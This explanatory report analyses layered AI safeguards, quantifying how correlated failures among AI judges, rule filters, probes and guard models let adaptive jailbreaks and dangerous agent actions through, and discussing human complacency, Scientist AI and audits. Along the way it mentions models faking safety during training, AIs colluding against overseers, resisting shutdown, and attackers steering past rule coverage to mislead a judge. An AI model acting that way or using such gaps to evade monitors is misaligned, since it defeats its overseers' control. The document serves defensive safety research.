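Suppose two safeguards check the same request, and harm gets through only if both miss it. If they miss harmful requests with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

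joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both safeguards would fail if their failures were independent. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated, 1 if both always fail on the same cases, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no outcomes, which converts the correlation into a change in probability.

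If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, the share that both miss depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. It is 1% when ρ is 0, 2.8% when ρ is 0.2, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, the second safeguard still stops 45% of the harmful requests that the first misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

The formula also shows why a less reliable safeguard can be the better addition. Suppose a developer has a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests. If the developer adds a similar filter that also misses 10%, and the two filters' failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of harmful requests will get past both. If the developer instead adds a check that misses 20%, but whose failures are uncorrelated with the first filter's, 2% will get past both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail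 under unusual conditions, even over more reliable ones that fail under the same conditions as existing methods.

### Why different safeguards miss the same cases

Two safeguards that share no parts can still fail together, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose every safeguard catches the most obvious 80% of harmful requests and has an even chance of missing each of the other 20%. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. Two of them jointly miss 20% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, even though neither affects the other's decision on any request. Ten of them jointly miss about one harmful request in 5,000, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in 10 billion.

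Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

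Programs written by AI show the same pattern. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Nogueira and colleagues compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems and found that different models' programs often failed the same tests. Using different models helped, but a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

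### Conditions that several training methods share

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by checking seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The table shows their judgments for five of the techniques. "Yes" means the condition could make the technique fail.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activations linked to a concept such as honesty, and circuit breaking is one form of it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

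| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept much extra cost or lower performance | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI abilities grow extremely far or in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be safe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems cooperate against their overseers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
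| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model harmful more widely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Human feedback and AI feedback are among the easiest methods to use, but they share five of the seven conditions. A developer who adds AI feedback to human feedback may therefore gain little protection against a model that only pretends to be safe. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. But nobody has yet built debate into a leading model, and Dung and Mai leave open whether the two methods would work together.

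The table contains no measured correlations, only judgments that Dung and Mai call exploratory. Two techniques that share a failure condition might still differ greatly in how often it makes them fail. The comparison covers only methods that change a model's training or design. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the methods compared.

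### AI judges and fixed rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on an AI agent fail together. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands to delete files or change access rights, and 560 of them were dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The others were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and return a verdict.

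The table compares a pair of judges, both Claude models, with a pair made up of the fixed rules and one of those judges.

| Pair | Dangerous actions each misses | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 | about 1.3 |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 | about 2.1 |

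Adding a second judge halves the number of dangerous actions that get through, but an independent judge would have cut it by about 90%. The fixed rules are slightly less accurate than the second judge, yet pairing them with a judge leaves a quarter as many misses.

The last column answers a practical question: how many independent safeguards would give the same protection? Yang calculates it as

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

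Here P is the actual joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p₁p₂). For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. It would be 2 if the two safeguards were independent, and 1 if they had equal miss rates and always failed together.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI model paired with a DeepSeek model counted as 1.26 or 1.38 layers, depending on how Yang treated verdicts that sent an action to a person for review. The 5.2% and 1.3% figures count such verdicts as successful. If no reviewer is available, the two Claude judges' joint miss rate rises to 6.3%, while the rate for the rules and the judge stays the same.

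Yang also took each possible group of three judges from a panel of four and counted how many of the group's misses another check would catch. Counting a request for human review as a miss, the fixed rules caught 86 misses across the four groups, and the remaining judge caught 22. More accurate rules did not necessarily catch more of the judges' misses. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which by itself missed 86% of dangerous actions, caught nine of the groups' misses.

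The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on some of the actions and added rules after seeing where they failed on others. On a separate set about cloud computing and related systems, which the rules were not designed for, they missed 53% of dangerous actions. A check with that miss rate lets through about half of what a second check misses, even if their failures are unrelated. On another team's collection of risky programs, where every check missed most cases, the failures of paired rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

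The result for the pair in the table also rests on only seven joint misses, so the true joint-miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test did not establish that they were independent.

Most importantly, nobody adapted attacks to these checks. Someone who knew what the rules covered could choose a dangerous action outside them and then focus on misleading the judge. The count of 2.1 layers comes from a fixed set of actions, so it gives no assurance against a determined attacker.

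### Seven safeguards against an adapting attacker

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a chat model, using 100 harmful requests and attacks that adapt to the safeguards. The strongest was a guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion weights. The others were two probes, two filters that look for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the replies.

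They point out that people often confuse three questions about layered safeguards, each of which needs its own test.

| Question | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers get help with the same harmful requests past both safeguards? | Attack each safeguard separately, with wording adapted to it | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards other than the guard model, about the same as with no safeguards at all |
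| Do both safeguards miss the same wording? | Show each safeguard the same 800 attack prompts | Four of the seven changed almost nothing |
| How often does an attacker beat the whole system? | Attack all the safeguards together | 57% for the six without the guard model, although separate tests predicted 47% |

The high correlations between safeguards in the first row arise mostly because the model gives in more easily on some requests than on others. When the researchers attacked the unprotected model in three separate runs, the runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62 between two runs. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The test could not show that any particular pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond these differences in difficulty.

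The joint-failure formula applies to the question in the second row, because both safeguards have to see the same input. Here a high correlation can mean that neither safeguard blocks anything. One of the filters and one of the probes had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The other probe caught 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none after the attack reworded them.

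A company that protects a model needs the answer to the third question, and separate tests overestimated the protection. When the researchers attacked the six safeguards one at a time, all six failed for 47% of the harmful requests, but an attack on the six together succeeded for 57%. The combination was still better than the strongest safeguard alone, which let through 65%. When the researchers tested four pairs of safeguards in the same way, no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

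Adding the guard model made a large difference. All seven safeguards together let through 2% of attacks and the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference too small to be meaningful, so the guard model provided nearly all of the protection. However, a second type of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with about one thirtieth of the search effort. The researchers ran that attack against each safeguard separately, so the result does not show whether the other six would have made up for the guard model's weakness.

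Combining the safeguards also produced more false refusals than separate tests had suggested. A harmless request gets an answer only if every safeguard lets it through, so refusals add up. Of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these 23 refusals to interactions between safeguards, since some change the prompt or reply that others then judge. Ordinary requests look less suspicious than the test requests, so everyday users would probably see fewer refusals.

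Overlap between safeguards lets more attacks through, but it also reduces false refusals. Of the harmless requests, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards. The figure would have been 81% if the safeguards had refused requests independently, but they often refused the same ones. Adding a very different safeguard may catch more attacks, but it may also refuse harmless requests that the others would have allowed.

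These results come from small, old models. The main one, Vicuna-7B, dates from 2023 and has 7 billion weights. The researchers chose it partly because it is easy to jailbreak, since they could not measure how failures overlap on a model that hardly ever fails. When they repeated the test on Llama-2-7b, which refuses more readily, the six safeguards let through 6.3% of harmful requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The predictions were therefore too favourable on both models, but the percentages may be very different for today's commercial services. The tests also covered only single-message jailbreaks.

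McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that an attack designed for layered safeguards often beat a system that had stopped conventional attacks. They still consider layering a sound principle.

### The case for one strong safeguard

Developers have limited money and staff, so they may have to choose between making one safeguard very good and building several that are only fair. A single safeguard that misses 0.5% of harmful requests is better than three that each miss 20%, because the three together would miss 0.8% even if their failures were independent. If their failures overlapped the way Yang found that AI judges' failures do, the three would do much worse.

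The argument is stronger when a capable attacker looks for a route through every layer. Someone skilled enough to defeat one weak filter may need little extra effort to defeat five similar ones. RAND's analysis of model weight security makes a comparable point about hackers who know of many software flaws that defenders don't, and who may therefore get past every ordinary layer.

A single safeguard is also easier to understand. Engineers can examine it closely and may be able to argue clearly why it works. Each additional safeguard creates new interactions, as the 23 unexpected refusals illustrate, and attackers may find weaknesses in those interactions too.

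Defenders of layering can reply that a developer with enough resources can use a weaker safeguard alongside a strong one. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices only 60%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 8% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone. The benefit shrinks if they tend to overlook the same hazards. If their misses had a correlation of 0.43, the figure for Yang's two judges, they would miss about 16%.

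A developer may also be wrong about how strong its best safeguard is. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that a filter misses only 0.1% of harmful requests, but sees a 5% chance that attackers have found a method that works half the time. The expected miss rate is then about 2.6%, nearly all due to that 5% chance. Adding an independent check that misses 20% of harmful requests would reduce the expected rate to about 0.5%. This concern is realistic, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model would have looked six times as strong as it was against one type of attack if it had been tested only against the other.

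Another reply is that no single safeguard covers every harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes safeguards at different stages as complements because each addresses a different failure. For example, if someone plants false information in the material an agent reads, a check on the agent's final action cannot fully undo the damage, because the action may look reasonable given that information.

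These replies support adding different kinds of safeguards much more than adding more of the same kind. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one faulty component cannot defeat them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes separating safeguards by mechanism, model and organisation. For an agent that pays invoices, a company might combine an AI judge, a fixed payment limit in the bank's software and a weekly check by an accountant using bank records. Three AI judges reading the same payment request would probably offer less protection, even if three different companies had built them.

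On the available evidence, a developer facing skilled attackers should first make sure that at least one safeguard withstands strong and varied attacks, because six weak measures did not come close to replacing the guard model. After that, money is probably better spent on a different kind of check than on a second guard model trained on similar examples.

### When people rely on the next check

Extra safeguards can also make people less careful. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to American nuclear sites after the September 11, 2001 attacks could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains the three ways Sagan thought this could happen.

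A common cause can disable every layer, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 airliner cut all of its supposedly redundant hydraulic lines. People can also shirk, checking less carefully because others will check too. Norman suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which had switches installed upside down although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Finally, people can overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel protected, like drivers who speed up when they have seat belts.

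Norman adds that conscientious employees defeat safeguards that prevent them from doing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. The Claude Code users who approved almost every command in advance did something similar.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three ideas. A simulation can show that such an effect is possible, but its size depends on the assumptions, so experiments with people are more informative.

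*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, much as doctors search X-rays for signs of cancer. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one checking after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither reduced their effort, but when the second person could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

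Some kinds of double check have worked less well. Cymek describes an earlier study of people who monitored an automated chemical plant. Members of two-person teams reduced their checking so much that the team did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

An automated first check can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Half of them checked boards on which a robot had already marked defects, and the robot was right so often that they had good reason to trust it. Near the end, it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups moved the viewing window over nearly the whole board, so the first group had apparently looked at the defects they missed without paying enough attention to notice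 them.

The robot and the student together probably still did better than a student alone. The robot marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last set of boards, and with the student's finds added, each pair could find about 22. Students working alone would have found about 20 if they found all defects at the same rate as the five the robot missed.

Complacency could be much worse in other settings. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models an engineer who can identify 85% of hazards alone but first reads an AI analysis that identifies 65%. In the model, the two together identify only 68%. This result depends on assumed numbers. One assumption is that a reviewer who sees the AI's analysis keeps only 17% of their ability to find further hazards, before any loss from time pressure, but people in the circuit-board experiment kept nearly 80%. That experiment was a short laboratory task and not a safety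 review, so the right figure for AI developers is unknown.

Companies can reduce complacency by hiding the result of the first check until the second is complete. This takes more time, because the second reviewer cannot focus on the cases the first found suspicious. Companies can also slip known problems into the queue, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to baggage scans, and measure how many the reviewers catch.

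Engineers might maintain a filter less carefully if another filter follows it. If a strong classifier blocks almost every dangerous request, a team has less reason to notice or repair a weakness in the model's own refusals. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused dangerous biology requests had such a weakness alongside effective classifiers, although nothing published shows that complacency caused it.

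### Safety by design

A developer could also try to remove a cause of failure that many safeguards share, instead of adding another safeguard. Several rows in Dung and Mai's table involve a model that pursues its own goals. Such a model might pretend to be safe during training or cooperate with another AI that is supposed to monitor it. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid this problem by having no goals.

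The proposed system has two main parts. One develops theories that could explain a set of observations and estimates how likely each theory is. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives the uncertainty of its answers. For example, if asked why a bridge is vibrating, it might assign a 70% probability to wind and 20% to traffic. It would not decide to close the bridge or try to persuade anyone to close it. If the system works, one design change would address several conditions under which ordinary training methods fail.

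Dung and Mai think the main obstacle is that such systems are likely to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted the design could fall behind its competitors. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it. It is also uncertain whether a very capable system would remain without goals. Even without goals, it could give accurate answers that people misuse, such as chemistry explanations that help someone commit a poisoning.

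Safety by design could therefore reduce the need for some safeguards but would not replace all of them. Bengio and colleagues also intend Scientist AI to be usable as a guardrail for other AI systems, where it would be one layer among several. Because its design is so different, it might fail on different cases than an ordinary AI judge does, but nobody has measured this.

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping alternative techniques in reserve. For example, if models trained with current methods began to resist being shut down, a developer could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely. A reserve technique adds no protection until it is used, but it gives the developer an option if the usual methods all turn out to share a serious weakness.

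### Why an audit does not block a request

An audit does not act on individual requests, so it is not another layer of defence, though people sometimes count it as one. *Towards Safe World Models* lists assurance separately from prevention and detection. Assurance concerns whether the evidence for a system's safety still holds. If an auditor finds that a filter misses 5% of requests for scam messages, the filter will keep missing 5% until someone improves it.

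The joint-failure formula therefore does not apply to an audit. Auditors look for faults in a system and never see the requests that customers send. If they overlook 20% of serious faults and the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but this is not the share of harmful requests that get through, because the 20% is a share of faults rather than requests.

An audit reduces harm only if it finds a fault and the developer repairs it. Suppose 30% of new models have a serious fault, auditors find 80% of these faults, and developers repair 75% of the faults found. The share of models with a serious fault falls from 30% to 12%. If developers repair none, it stays at 30%, even if auditors find every fault. The Belfer Center's researchers found a documented company response to only 14% of significant findings, so the developer's response may often be the weak point.

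Auditors can still provide evidence of how often the safeguards fail together, which the safeguards themselves cannot. Auditors can attack the complete system, switch off one safeguard at a time and record which cases each one misses. This takes a lot of testing. Even with 560 dangerous actions, Yang had only seven joint misses from which to estimate how well the fixed rules and an AI judge work together.

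An audit can affect which models reach customers if a law or a company's own rules forbid releasing a model that fails it. A failed audit then provides the evidence for blocking the release. After release, only safeguards running at the time of a harmful request can stop it.
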